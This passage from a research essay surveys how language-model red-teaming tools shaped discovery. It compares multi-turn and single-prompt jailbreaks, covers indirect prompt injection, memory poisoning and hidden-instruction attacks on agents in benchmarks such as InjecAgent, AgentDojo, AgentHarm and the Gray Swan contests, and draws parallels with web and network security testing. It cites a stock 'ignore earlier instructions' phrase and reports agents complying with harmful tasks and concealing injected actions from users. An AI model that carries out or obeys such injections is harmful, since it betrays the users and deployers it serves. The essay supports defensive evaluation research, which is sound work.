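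The same experiments allow a rough comparison between conversations and repeated single prompts. In the table, each SEMA attempt is a whole conversation, while each attempt by the other two methods is a single prompt.

| Target | Attacker | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | SEMA | 79.8% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Jailbreak-R1 | 19.6% | 70.5% | 93.5% |
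| GPT-4.1-mini | ADV-LLM | 27.9% | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SEMA | 70.6% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak-R1 | 10.0% | 45.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ADV-LLM | 70.0% | 96.5% | 99.8% |

Against GPT-4.1-mini, one SEMA conversation of at most seven messages did better than ten single prompts from either rival. Against Llama 3.1 8B, however, five ADV-LLM prompts succeeded 92.6% of the time, compared with 70.6% for one SEMA conversation. Both methods had an advantage on Llama, since ADV-LLM was trained on a closely related model and SEMA was trained against Llama 3.1 8B itself. Whether one conversation did better than several single prompts depended on the target and the rival attack.

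Another experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of turns. They trained versions of a small attacker model with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten turns, then gave each version one attempt per request. Success rose as the limit increased to seven turns, then fell at ten, perhaps because the small attacker couldn't plan conversations that long well. This is evidence against the critic, because the attacker model, training method and number of attempts stayed the same. However, the amount of text the attackers produced in training rose and fell in the same way, so the benefit could come partly from longer attacks. The target was also a small model, with about 3 billion parameters.

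### An experiment that varies only the interface

A fair comparison of conversations and single prompts would use the same goals, target settings and attacker for both. It would also fix how many replies the attacker may draw from the target, how many the judge may score, and the rules for retries and restarts. The same number of replies can take different amounts of computation, because the target rereads the earlier conversation at every turn, so researchers should report tokens as well. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving undisguised requests the same budget as the attack and reporting success at several budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack.

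None of the existing experiments measured whether testers who don't already know an attack are more likely to find it with one interface than with another. Gibbs and colleagues changed only the format, but they used finished attacks. Zhang and colleagues controlled the budgets, but only among multi-turn attacks. Feng and colleagues varied the number of turns, but told their attacker to approach the request indirectly.

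Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to remove, because any current model used as the attacker probably has descriptions of Crescendo in its training data. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting new weaknesses in a harmless target. They might train the shop assistant to grant a forbidden discount after certain unusual sequences of topics, then confirm that each sequence works both as a conversation and as one merged prompt. Any difference in results would then come from how easily the attacker found the weaknesses in each format.

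The researchers would randomly assign testers, including people and copies of one attacker model, to two versions of the same tool. In one version, every message opens a new conversation. In the other, the conversation continues until the tester resets it. Testers in both groups keep a full log of their own attempts, so they can adapt. Their instructions give the goal but don't suggest a strategy. Each session allows 60 replies and the same number of tokens. A program checks the order database for a discount, so the results don't depend on unreliable judges.

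| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Both groups find the weaknesses equally fast | The interface was not the obstacle |
| The conversation group is faster, but the other group catches up with a larger budget | The single-prompt interface delays discovery |
| The single-prompt group keeps missing some weaknesses at every budget tested | The interface hides attacks that it could express |
| The single-prompt group is faster | Conversations use up tries without helping the search |

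If attackers found a given weakness in 20% of sessions in one group and 30% in the other, the experiment would need about 290 sessions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Planted weaknesses may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A second round could use an ordinary model as the target and a model released before Crescendo, such as Mixtral, as the attacker. That would be closer to the situation in 2023, although Mixtral may have learned about gradual escalation from users' posts.

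## Did the same design hide attacks on agents and stored state?

Researchers described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, a year before Microsoft released PyRIT, so single-turn testing did not delay its discovery. But the first benchmark to measure it in agents did not appear until March 2024, and benchmarks that follow a poisoned memory from one session into the next seem to have appeared only in 2026. In the meantime, a developer who relied on chat tests could easily have thought an agent was safer than it was.

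### What a text-only test misses

A text-only test of the shop assistant cannot plant a note in the order file or check whether the price has changed.

In *memory poisoning*, an attacker gets an agent to store false information or instructions that influence it later. Suppose the planted note tells the assistant to remember that a certain customer always gets ten percent off. The assistant saves this, tells the customer where the parcel is, and ends the session without changing any price. A week later the customer places an order, and the assistant retrieves the saved instruction and applies the discount. A tester who checked the order database after the first session would have found nothing wrong.

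Three things have to happen for this attack to work, so its chance of success is a product:

`P(harm) = P(write) · P(retrieve | write) · P(act | retrieve)`

`P(write)` is the probability that the agent stores the false information, `P(retrieve | write)` that it later looks up that information, and `P(act | retrieve)` that it then does what the attacker wants. If the values were 50%, 40% and 50%, one attack in ten would succeed, but a test that covered only the first session would measure a 0% success rate.

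### How researchers found indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, found the attack by building applications. Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, they wrote a small chat program with tools for searching the web, reading pages, handling email and storing notes. Each tool returned text that they had prepared, so they could put instructions in it and watch what the model did. They used no scanner, and got their ideas by working out how a list of conventional computer security threats, such as data theft, malware and remote control, might apply to a model that reads outside text.

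The researchers then tested real products, including Bing Chat, which could read the user's open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They hid instructions in the code of a page on their own computer, and Bing Chat followed them. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak into the chat, but similar text on a web page still worked. A tester who used only the chat box would have concluded that the filter was effective.

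The same paper demonstrates memory poisoning. An injected instruction made the agent save part of the attack in its notes. The researchers reset the agent, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The attack then took effect again, harmlessly making the agent talk like a pirate. The demonstration uses GPT-4, so it dates from March 2023 or later.

Greshake and colleagues give examples rather than success rates, and one of their attacks, on a code-completion tool, worked much less well inside larger programs. But they demonstrated these attacks almost as soon as companies began connecting chat models to the web. Their background in computer security may have helped, because mixing up data and instructions is an old problem in that field. Researchers who had worked on text classifiers were used to an attacker who writes the whole input.

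### From demonstration to benchmark

The first benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), appeared in March 2024. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each case assumes the agent has already called the right tool. The model receives the user's request and the tool's poisoned result, and the software records which action the model chooses next. If the attacker wants to steal data, GPT-4 generates made-up data in place of what the agent would have retrieved, and the software checks whether the agent then sends it to the attacker.

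An agent based on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases. When Zhan and colleagues added a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the rate rose to 47%. The same phrase cut the attack's success rate on Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%, so a tool that sent only attacks with the phrase would have made Claude 2 look safer than it was.

InjecAgent is close to a single-turn test with a tool result pasted into the prompt. A text-only tool could have run much of it in early 2023 if somebody had thought to let the attacker write the tool result instead of the user's message. The interface would have accepted the attack, as it would have accepted many-shot jailbreaking.

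Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo three months later and criticised InjecAgent for simulating single-turn scenarios in which the agent never has to plan. Their own tests run as follows:

1. **Set up the environment.** The software loads invented data, such as hotels, emails and bank transactions, and gives the agent tools that can read or change it. Some of the text is a placeholder for an attack, in a spot that an outsider could realistically control.
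2. **Choose a user task.** For example, the user asks for the cheapest top-rated hotel in London.
3. **Choose an injection task.** This is the attacker's goal, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris. A short program turns the goal into text and puts it in the placeholders. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls it requires, so the software can choose placeholders that the agent will actually read.
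4. **Run the agent.** It decides for itself which tools to call, and some tasks take as many as 18 calls.
5. **Check the state.** One function compares the data before and after the run to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Another checks whether the Paris booking exists.

Within each environment, every user task meets every injection task:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
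|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** |

The collection has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Testers can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check that it can carry it out. Without that check, an agent too weak to book the Paris hotel would look secure.

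Early agents' limited ability may be part of the reason that benchmarks took more than a year to appear. In AgentDojo's first tests, even the best models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks when nobody was attacking them, and the more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. In a similar benchmark in early 2023, many attacks would probably have failed only because the agent wasn't able to carry them out.

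Habit explains less here than it did for conversations. Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr worked on JailbreakBench, whose software stores each attack as a single string, and also on AgentDojo, which came out later the same spring and uses a different format built for agents.

### Models that refuse in chat and comply as agents

AgentDojo assumes an honest user. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) covers users who openly ask an agent to do something harmful. It has 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and expands them to 440 by varying the amount of detail and adding hints. Each task requires two to eight tools. The score depends mainly on whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, so an agent that agrees to a task but does it badly scores low.

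They also rewrote some tasks as chat requests that a model could answer without tools. The table compares how often models refused the original tasks and the chat versions, first as plain requests and then with a jailbreak template developed for chatbots.

| Model | Plain, chat | Plain, agent | Template, chat | Template, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
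| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% | 72.7% | 29.5% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model refused less often as an agent, but some differences are small. The paper gives 76 tasks, but its percentages all fit whole numbers out of 44. If 44 is the right count, the 6.9-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with plain requests would be three tasks.

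The template results matter more for tool design. In chat, the template failed nearly three times out of four on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a tester might have dropped it. When the same model ran as an agent, the template got past the refusal about 70% of the time. Chat testing had produced an attack that worked on agents, but chat results were a poor guide to how well it would work there.

One attack in AgentHarm changes a setting and adds no text. Many companies that sell access to models let developers require the model to call a tool. When Andriushchenko and colleagues turned this setting on, Claude 3 Haiku's harm score rose from 11.1% to 33.9%. A red-teaming tool that represents an attack as a string cannot record this setting.

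Kumar et al. (2025) found a larger effect in the best-known study of this kind, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, which tested 100 harmful behaviours suited to a web browser. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o went along with 12% of them as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. When people reworded the requests, the agent pursued 98 of the 100. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar experiment by another group, in which the underlying model refused every malicious task but the web agent did not refuse 46.6% of them.

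GPT-4o's gap was 62 points in the browser study and 23 in AgentHarm, so the gap depends heavily on the tasks and setup. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that companies concentrated their refusal training on chat. Developers' instructions to agents may also explain part of the difference between chatbots and agents. AgentHarm's prompt told the agent to call all the necessary tools and not to ask questions. Adding a sentence that told GPT-4o to refuse malicious requests cut its harm score from 48.4% to 16.6%.

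### New attacks in an existing environment

Even with a good environment, people still have to devise the attacks. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in AgentDojo at the time. CAISI staff worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks using some of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, then tried them on the rest.

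The best existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the best new one succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. The target and the type of environment stayed the same, so the 70-point difference came from the attacks. A company that ran AgentDojo with the supplied attacks would have measured the right kind of failure but greatly underestimated the risk.

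CAISI also added goals that AgentDojo lacked. One was to get the agent to run a program from an untrusted address, so CAISI gave the agent a working Linux command line. Across five goals, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have brought the rate close to 100%, so some goals must have been much harder than others.

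Where an attack enters also matters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo to send identical text to 13 models by two routes. One route placed it at the end of a tool's output, the usual place for an indirect injection. The other placed it at the end of the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding whether to use the tool.

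| Model | Attack in tool output | Attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Testing only tool outputs would make Gemini 3 Flash look like the much safer choice, while testing only descriptions would make it look like the less safe one. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two tests. About 39 would be expected to change if the rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank on one test barely predicted its rank on the other.

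For most individual models, however, testing only tool outputs hid little. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's success rate for tool outputs with the higher of its two rates. The median difference was only 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1 but drops to about 4.3 without Gemini 3 Flash. Testing one route therefore probably gives a fair idea of the risk for a typical model, but a very wrong one for a few.

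### The public contests

Contests let many people look for new attacks at once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran two large contests on agents in 2025 with support from government institutes and leading AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the earlier contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later one.

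| | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Route | chat and outside data | outside data only |

In the earlier contest, participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks through outside data succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These are the clearest figures on what a test confined to the chat box would miss, but they don't come from a controlled experiment, since participants chose which attacks to try and how much work to put into them.

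The organisers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran a selection of them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after one attempt, and most models broke them in nearly every scenario after ten. Because the organisers kept only high-quality attacks that had already worked, these figures measure how often known attacks work on other models, not how easily a newcomer would find a working attack.

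The later contest added a concealment requirement to 34 of its 41 scenarios: an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and an instruction hidden in a marketing message tells the assistant to mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a pleasant but incomplete answer. Because a successful attack in these scenarios leaves no sign in the final reply, a judge that read only that reply would pass the agent.

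Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants broke every model at least once, and that attacks that broke the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Successes accumulated steadily throughout the contest, which suggests that participants were not running out of ideas. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so some later successes may be earlier ones with a few words changed.

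### Attacks that wait for a later session

AgentDojo did not cover attacks that wait for a later task, though Debenedetti and colleagues knew they were possible. One defence they tested lets the agent choose the tools it needs for a task before it reads any outside text, then blocks the rest. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. But they pointed out that if a user gives an agent several tasks in a row, an injected instruction could tell it to wait for one that makes the tools the attack needs available.

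Two years later, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) still described AgentDojo and InjecAgent as single-session tests and introduced MPBench, which tests two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. MPBench separately measures whether an attack gets into the agent's memory and whether the stored text affects a later session, so a developer can see which safeguards failed. If the agent stores the planted discount but never acts on it, the safeguards on reading memory are working but those on writing to it are not. All the experiments used the same underlying model, so they cannot show how much the choice of model matters.

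*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user, which the assistant could use after the original text was gone. Warnings in the prompt helped inconsistently. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) then tested five memory systems on 155 sequences of sessions. All five were susceptible, but the consequences varied widely across systems, so a result for one product may not apply to another.

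The three years between the pirate demonstration and these benchmarks are the longest delay in this history, and the single-session format is a plausible cause of some of it. A benchmark normally resets the environment before every test so that one case cannot affect the next. This makes results repeatable, but it also erases whatever the agent has stored. Repeatability had also been a reason to favour single prompts in 2023.

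Researchers already knew about the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2024 method called AgentPoison that attacks agents through their memory or the documents they consult. There was also less to test at first, because long-term memory was still rare in commercial assistants in early 2023. The delay therefore affected comparisons between products much more than it affected specialists' awareness of the problem.

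### Tools built around environments

Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024, lets testers write an agent's tools and scoring rules as ordinary code. In AgentHarm, which runs on Inspect, each tool is a short function that returns a prepared answer, such as a list of search results, and a scoring function checks the agent's calls afterwards. The US institute later connected AgentDojo to Inspect in NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so testers can run injection tests and harmful-request tests with the same software.

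Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, does not need prepared answers. One model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the tools' results during the conversation, and another model scores the transcript. A tester can describe the shop in a paragraph and start at once, and the auditor may try approaches the tester had not considered. But there is no order database, so the auditor has to keep track of what each price should be, and an injection might mislead it along with the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues saw this risk in both simulated tools and model judges.

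In *OpenART* (2026), each test is a whole scenario with a harmless task, a working environment, and a hidden set of safety conditions that the agent must not break. The environment can change while these conditions stay the same. For the shop, the condition might be that no order has an unauthorised discount, whether the agent meets a planted note, a false memory or a persuasive customer. A tester can then detect a violation without having predicted which of these would cause it.

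The general tools began as software that sends messages and later added features for testing agents, such as PyRIT's routine for indirect injection. In a May 2026 overview, Dheekonda and colleagues also list attacks through images, audio and video in PyRIT and prompt-injection probes in garak, but they mention no inbox or database in either tool or in Promptfoo. A competitor's short summary is weak evidence that these features are missing, but their absence would fit the way the tools developed.

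A tester can connect any of the three tools to a working agent, but must then supply the order file, plant the note, and write a test that checks the price. Testers can build the attack with these tools, but get little help from them in discovering it.

### What the environments leave out

Most of these environments are partly fictional. AgentHarm's tools have no side effects, so when an agent sends an email, no real email goes out. In the late-2025 contest, a language model simulated some of the tool results, and participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually can't. Such tests can overstate the risk, because a simulated tool may be easier to misuse than a real one with its own access controls. They can also understate it, because a real system has weaknesses that nobody thought to simulate.

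Gray Swan has repeated its injection contest several times since, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest in which participants attack agent software that companies use. Reflection, which built the Beam model and co-sponsors the contest, calls it the most realistic so far.

Episodes also tend to be short. In AgentHarm, the user sends one message and never follows up. In the late-2025 contest, the attacker wrote one piece of text and the agent had one turn to respond, although it could call several tools within that turn. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out attackers who adapt to what the agent does. These tests still use a single turn, even though the system being tested is now an agent with email and a command line.

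These tests also usually give the attacker only one way in. The attacker controls outside data in InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and the chat in AgentHarm. A dishonest customer of the shop could use both by writing a note in the order file and then asking friendly questions that lead the assistant to open it. The note and the questions might each fail alone, so testing them separately could miss the vulnerability.

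Attacks that pass between agents get even less attention. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated one with an email that made their assistant forward the same malicious instructions to everyone in the address book. Other assistants might then read them. AgentDojo, AgentHarm and the late-2025 contest each put only one agent at risk at a time, so they cannot show whether such a message would spread between agents.

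No tool covers every route, so some security guidance asks testers to report what they left out. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange run by the web security nonprofit OWASP, recommends listing every place where outside text can enter an agent, testing each one, and running single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. It also recommends putting test documents through the system's real import process instead of pasting them into a prompt, because the import may change or block them. The guide treats "coverage gaps" as "findings", so it recommends that the report include any threat categories that nobody tested.

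A report on the shop assistant that followed this advice might contain a table like this one, with invented results:

| Route | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, one message | 200 prompts | 0 discounts |
| Chat, several messages | 50 conversations | 6 discounts |
| Notes in order files | not tested | finding: unknown risk |
| Stored customer memories | not tested | finding: unknown risk |
| Messages from the warehouse's agent | not tested | finding: unknown risk |

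Without the last three rows, a manager would see a 12% problem in long conversations and might assume that the rest of the system was sound. The table takes almost no effort to produce and works with any tool, even one that can send only single prompts. But people can list a route as untested only if they know it exists. In January 2023, few people would have thought to include a row for web pages.

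## Have tools limited discovery in other kinds of security testing?

Nobody has yet measured whether people testing language models find more vulnerabilities with a conversational tool than with a single-prompt one. The closest evidence comes from website and network security, where researchers have compared tools that track state with tools that don't. The fields are also related because the red-teaming tool garak took its design from the network scanner Nmap.

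### Eleven scanners and a photo shop

A web vulnerability scanner follows links to find a site's pages and forms, submits hostile input through the forms, and checks the responses for signs of a flaw. In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) tested 11 of these scanners, which ranged in price from free to tens of thousands of dollars. They built WackoPicko, a working site for sharing and buying photos, and planted 16 flaws in it.

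Each scanner ran in three modes. In the first, it had only the home page's address, and in the second, it also had a login. In the third, a person first guided it through the site by uploading a photo, buying a photo and applying a coupon.

No scanner found more than six of the 16 flaws, and no scanner found eight of them in any mode. A group of students with average security skills found 15. Together, the scanners found seven of the ten flaws that any visitor could exploit but only one of the six that required a login, and they found that one only after a person had directed them to the page.

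| Flaw that every scanner missed | What a tester had to do |
|---|---|
| The site runs a database command hidden in a user's name | create an account, then open a page listing similar names |
| An uploaded photo can overwrite other files | log in and upload a photo |
| A photo comment can carry hostile code | log in, write a comment and confirm the preview |
| A coupon works repeatedly on one order | log in, fill a cart and apply the coupon again |
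| Paid photos are open to anyone with the address | obtain the address, then open it without paying |
| Administrators' session numbers are guessable | log in as an administrator and spot the pattern |
| The administrator's password is "admin" | try it and notice that it worked |
| Private profiles are visible without an account | change a number in the address and know that the page should be private |

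The first five take several steps, but that was not the only obstacle. Five scanners created accounts, but none found the database flaw. After a person demonstrated an upload, two scanners each uploaded more than a hundred photos and still missed the upload flaw.

The comment flaw is the closest to a multi-turn attack. One scanner, WebInspect, posted a comment that triggered the flaw but didn't report it. Doupé and colleagues think that most scanners stopped at the preview page because it made the hostile code harmless, although the flaw was on the next page. A tester who judges each message in a Crescendo conversation by its immediate reply could make the same mistake.

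### Giving a scanner a model of state

Two years later, Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues (2012), in *Enemy of the State*, built a scanner that works out a site's state from the outside. If the same request gets a different reply, something in between must have changed the state. For example, a shop's basket page has no checkout link at first, but has one after the scanner has added an item. The scanner works like this:

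1. **Crawl.** It makes one request at a time, usually following a link on the last page, as a person would. It compares pages by their links and forms and ignores changes in the text.
2. **Find the cause.** When a repeated request brings back a different page, it scores the requests in between and blames the one with the highest score.
3. **Merge states.** It combines states that behave alike, so that logging in and out repeatedly doesn't produce an endless list.
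4. **Attack.** It attacks the pages in the states where it found them. If an attack changes the state, it finds a way back or resets the whole application.

The score in the second step is

`score = 1 − (1 − (n_transition + 1)/(n_seen + 1))² + BOOST/(distance + 1)`

`n_seen` is how often the scanner has made the request, `n_transition` is how often that request has changed the state, and `distance` is how many requests came after it. `BOOST` is 0.2 for the type of request that usually submits data and 0.1 for the type that fetches a page. If the scanner has added an item to the basket once and made one request since, the basket request scores 0.85. A product page that it has fetched nine times without any change scores 0.29, even if it was the most recent request, so the scanner correctly identifies the basket request as the one that changed the state.

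The researchers built their scanner with attack components from w3af, an existing scanner, and also compared it with skipfish, a fast scanner. Their coverage figures use a simple page downloader as the baseline, and the table converts them into a direct comparison with w3af.

| Application | Account needed | Extra code reached, compared with w3af | Real flaws: state-aware | Real flaws: w3af | Real flaws: skipfish |
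|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery | no | 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WordPress 3 | no | 0.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WordPress 2 | no | 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vanilla Forums | yes | 30% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| PhpBB 2 | yes | 37% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SCARF | yes | 37% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| WackoPicko 2 | yes | 70% | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| PhpBB 3 | yes | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tracking state let the scanner reach much more code on sites with accounts, but barely any more elsewhere. The number of flaws found rose much less. The state-aware scanner found three flaws that neither of the other two scanners found, but on PhpBB 3 it reached 85% more code than w3af and found no flaws. On Vanilla Forums, skipfish reached less code than the page downloader and still found 15 flaws, though 14 had the same cause.

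At least one of the three new flaws was simple. It was in the comment form of SCARF, a conference management site, and w3af missed the flaw because it had logged itself out before testing the form. Skipfish reached the page but kept changing it, so it labelled the page as varying randomly and skipped its checks.

Doupé and colleagues attribute their scanner's whole gain in coverage over w3af to state tracking, but the scanners differed in other ways. Their scanner had a username and password and could log back in, while the others had only a saved login. It also ran the JavaScript on each page, which an earlier version of w3af did not do in the 2010 tests.

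The published solution did not become standard. Eleven years later, *EvoCrawl* (Guo, 2023) extended another research scanner because that scanner overlooked state transitions.

### Sequences of messages on a network

AFL is a widely used fuzzer that looks for crashes. It starts from a sample file, changes it at random, and keeps any version that makes the software run new code. *StateAFL* (2021) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs such fuzzers automatically, had found more than 30,000 bugs in 500 projects by June 2021. But it describes fuzzing research on stateful network protocols as still at an early stage.

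A file server may accept an upload only after it receives a username and a password, in that order. AFL's users knew that the tool handled such sequences poorly. One complained that it "only performs fuzzing with one input (a file)" and asked for support for sequences. Users could work around this by pasting all the messages into one file, much as researchers later merged conversations into one prompt. But AFL treats every part of the file alike, so it spends time altering the early messages and often breaks the login.

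Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2020), in *AFLNET*, made the sequence the unit of testing. Their fuzzer starts from recorded exchanges and uses the status codes in the server's replies to identify states. It picks a state to explore and splits a recorded sequence into three parts:

`M = ⟨M1, M2, M3⟩   →   M' = ⟨M1, mutate(M2), M3⟩`

AFLNet leaves `M1`, the messages that lead to the chosen state, unchanged. It alters the messages in `M2`, then sends the remaining messages, `M3`, because the effect of a change may appear only later. For example, if `M1` is the username and `M2` the password, altering the password leads to a "not logged in" state, and AFLNet saves that sequence for further testing.

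On LightFTP, a file server, AFLNet reached 121% more code branches than a version of AFL that could send data over a network but ignored state. On Live555, a video server that needs shorter sequences, it reached 3.5% more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

AFLNet found four flaws. The stateless fuzzer found three of them, usually taking somewhat longer, so it missed only one by ignoring state. Exploiting that flaw took two messages, and the first used an undocumented shortcut between two of the video server's states.

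A third tool, BooFuzz, used a detailed, handwritten model of the protocol and found none of the four. It could not have found the shortcut, because its model followed the official specification, which didn't include the shortcut. A tool that supports sequences can still miss an attack if its designers decided in advance which sequences were possible. A red-teaming tool that replays scripted conversations has the same weakness.

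A later paper by the same group, *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024), complicates the result. It compared AFLNet with and without state feedback on 12 servers, keeping code-coverage feedback on in both cases. State feedback increased the number of state transitions AFLNet observed by a median of about 80%, but increased code coverage by only 0.01% on average. On LightFTP, where AFLNet had done so well in 2020, state feedback reduced code coverage by 2.4%.

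Both versions in the 2024 test handled inputs as sequences of messages, which the stateless fuzzer of 2020 did not. So most of the original advantage on LightFTP probably came from handling sequences, and little from tracking state. If red teaming is similar, basic support for conversations matters more than an elaborate model of their state. Cisco's tests also suggest this, since all five of its multi-turn strategies worked about equally well on Mistral's model.

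State feedback helped more when the fuzzer could not observe the server's code. In that setting, it clearly increased coverage on 6 of the 12 servers, mostly ones with many distinct states. People who test commercial language models are in a similar position, because they see only the replies.

### How tools might shape research

*From Tools to Theories* (Gigerenzer, 1991) offers one explanation of how a tool could hold back a discovery. It argues that once a tool is entrenched in a field, it suggests new concepts to researchers and makes others more willing to accept them. By 1955, more than 80% of experimental articles in leading psychology journals used statistical inference. Psychologists then began to describe the mind as a statistician that weighs evidence and tests hypotheses.

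Two earlier cases support the argument. Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1940s that the mind works like a statistician, but his colleagues mostly misunderstood or rejected the idea. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone published a model mathematically equivalent to a later statistical theory of perception, but he never interpreted it that way.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The main example is neural networks, whose central ideas existed for decades before graphics chips made large ones practical to train.

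If Hooker's account applies to red teaming, researchers will know about multi-turn attacks but neglect them until the tools make them easy. AFL's users fit this pattern well, because they could describe exactly what the tool lacked. So does Scale AI's team, which knew about Crescendo but left it out of its tests because nobody had released the code.

Gigerenzer's account predicts that researchers who work with single prompts will fail to see the importance of a conversational attack even when they find one. The GCG researchers reported their two-message attack on Claude 2 only as an anecdote, which resembles Thurstone's missed step. HarmBench's omission of the 2022 dialogue test resembles the reception of Brunswik's idea. Cost may also have played a part in that omission, so Hooker's account could explain it too.

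Hooker's and Gigerenzer's accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for an experienced single-prompt tester who receives a free and convenient conversational tool. The tester should soon start using conversations if Hooker's account is right. If Gigerenzer's is right, the tester may keep writing self-contained prompts, and a newcomer who has only used a chat page might do better.

Applying Gigerenzer's account to red teaming stretches it, because he limits his main claim to a group of theories in cognitive psychology and knows of only one early case of each kind. His argument is also mainly about ideas that tools inspire, which does not show that a tool suppresses other ideas. Psychologists took about 15 years to adopt statistical inference, whereas AdvBench was seven months old when the first papers on escalating conversations appeared. So any entrenched tool would have to be the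 older practice of testing text classifiers one input at a time.

### Where the comparison with web and network testing fails

The state-aware scanner and AFLNet both assume that a system in the same state gives the same reply to the same input. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a scanner that treated every different reply as a change of state would raise constant false alarms. A tester could compare probabilities instead, as the Crescendo paper does in its swearing example, but this requires many samples or access to the model's probabilities.

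States are also harder to list in a conversation than on a file server or website. A file server labels many of its states with status codes, and a scanner can group web pages by their links. Even these methods have limits. One of the 11 scanners ran out of memory following WackoPicko's endless calendar, and Meng and colleagues concede that status codes may be a poor definition of state for some servers. In a conversation, every reply creates a history that may be new, and there is no agreed rule for when two histories count as the same state.

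Red-teaming tools also have no obvious equivalent of code coverage. A fuzzer can detect when an input reaches new code, even if nothing has gone wrong, and build on that partial progress. A language model runs much the same calculation on every prompt, so a red-teaming tool has to rely on its judge, which may detect an attack only once it has succeeded.

Web and network testers can often confirm a flaw by watching a server crash or a page run the code they planted. Jailbreaks are harder to confirm because judges often disagree about them. The closest parallel to a jailbreak in WackoPicko may be the reusable coupon, which the students noticed but no scanner did. The site worked as coded, so recognising the flaw required knowing what the shop's owner intended.

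The technical barrier to testing sequences was lower for chat models than for websites, at least until the models gained tools and memory. The state-aware scanner sometimes had to reset an entire application to undo one request, and it could not run on a site that other people were using. A chat tester can often return to an earlier point by deleting the later turns.

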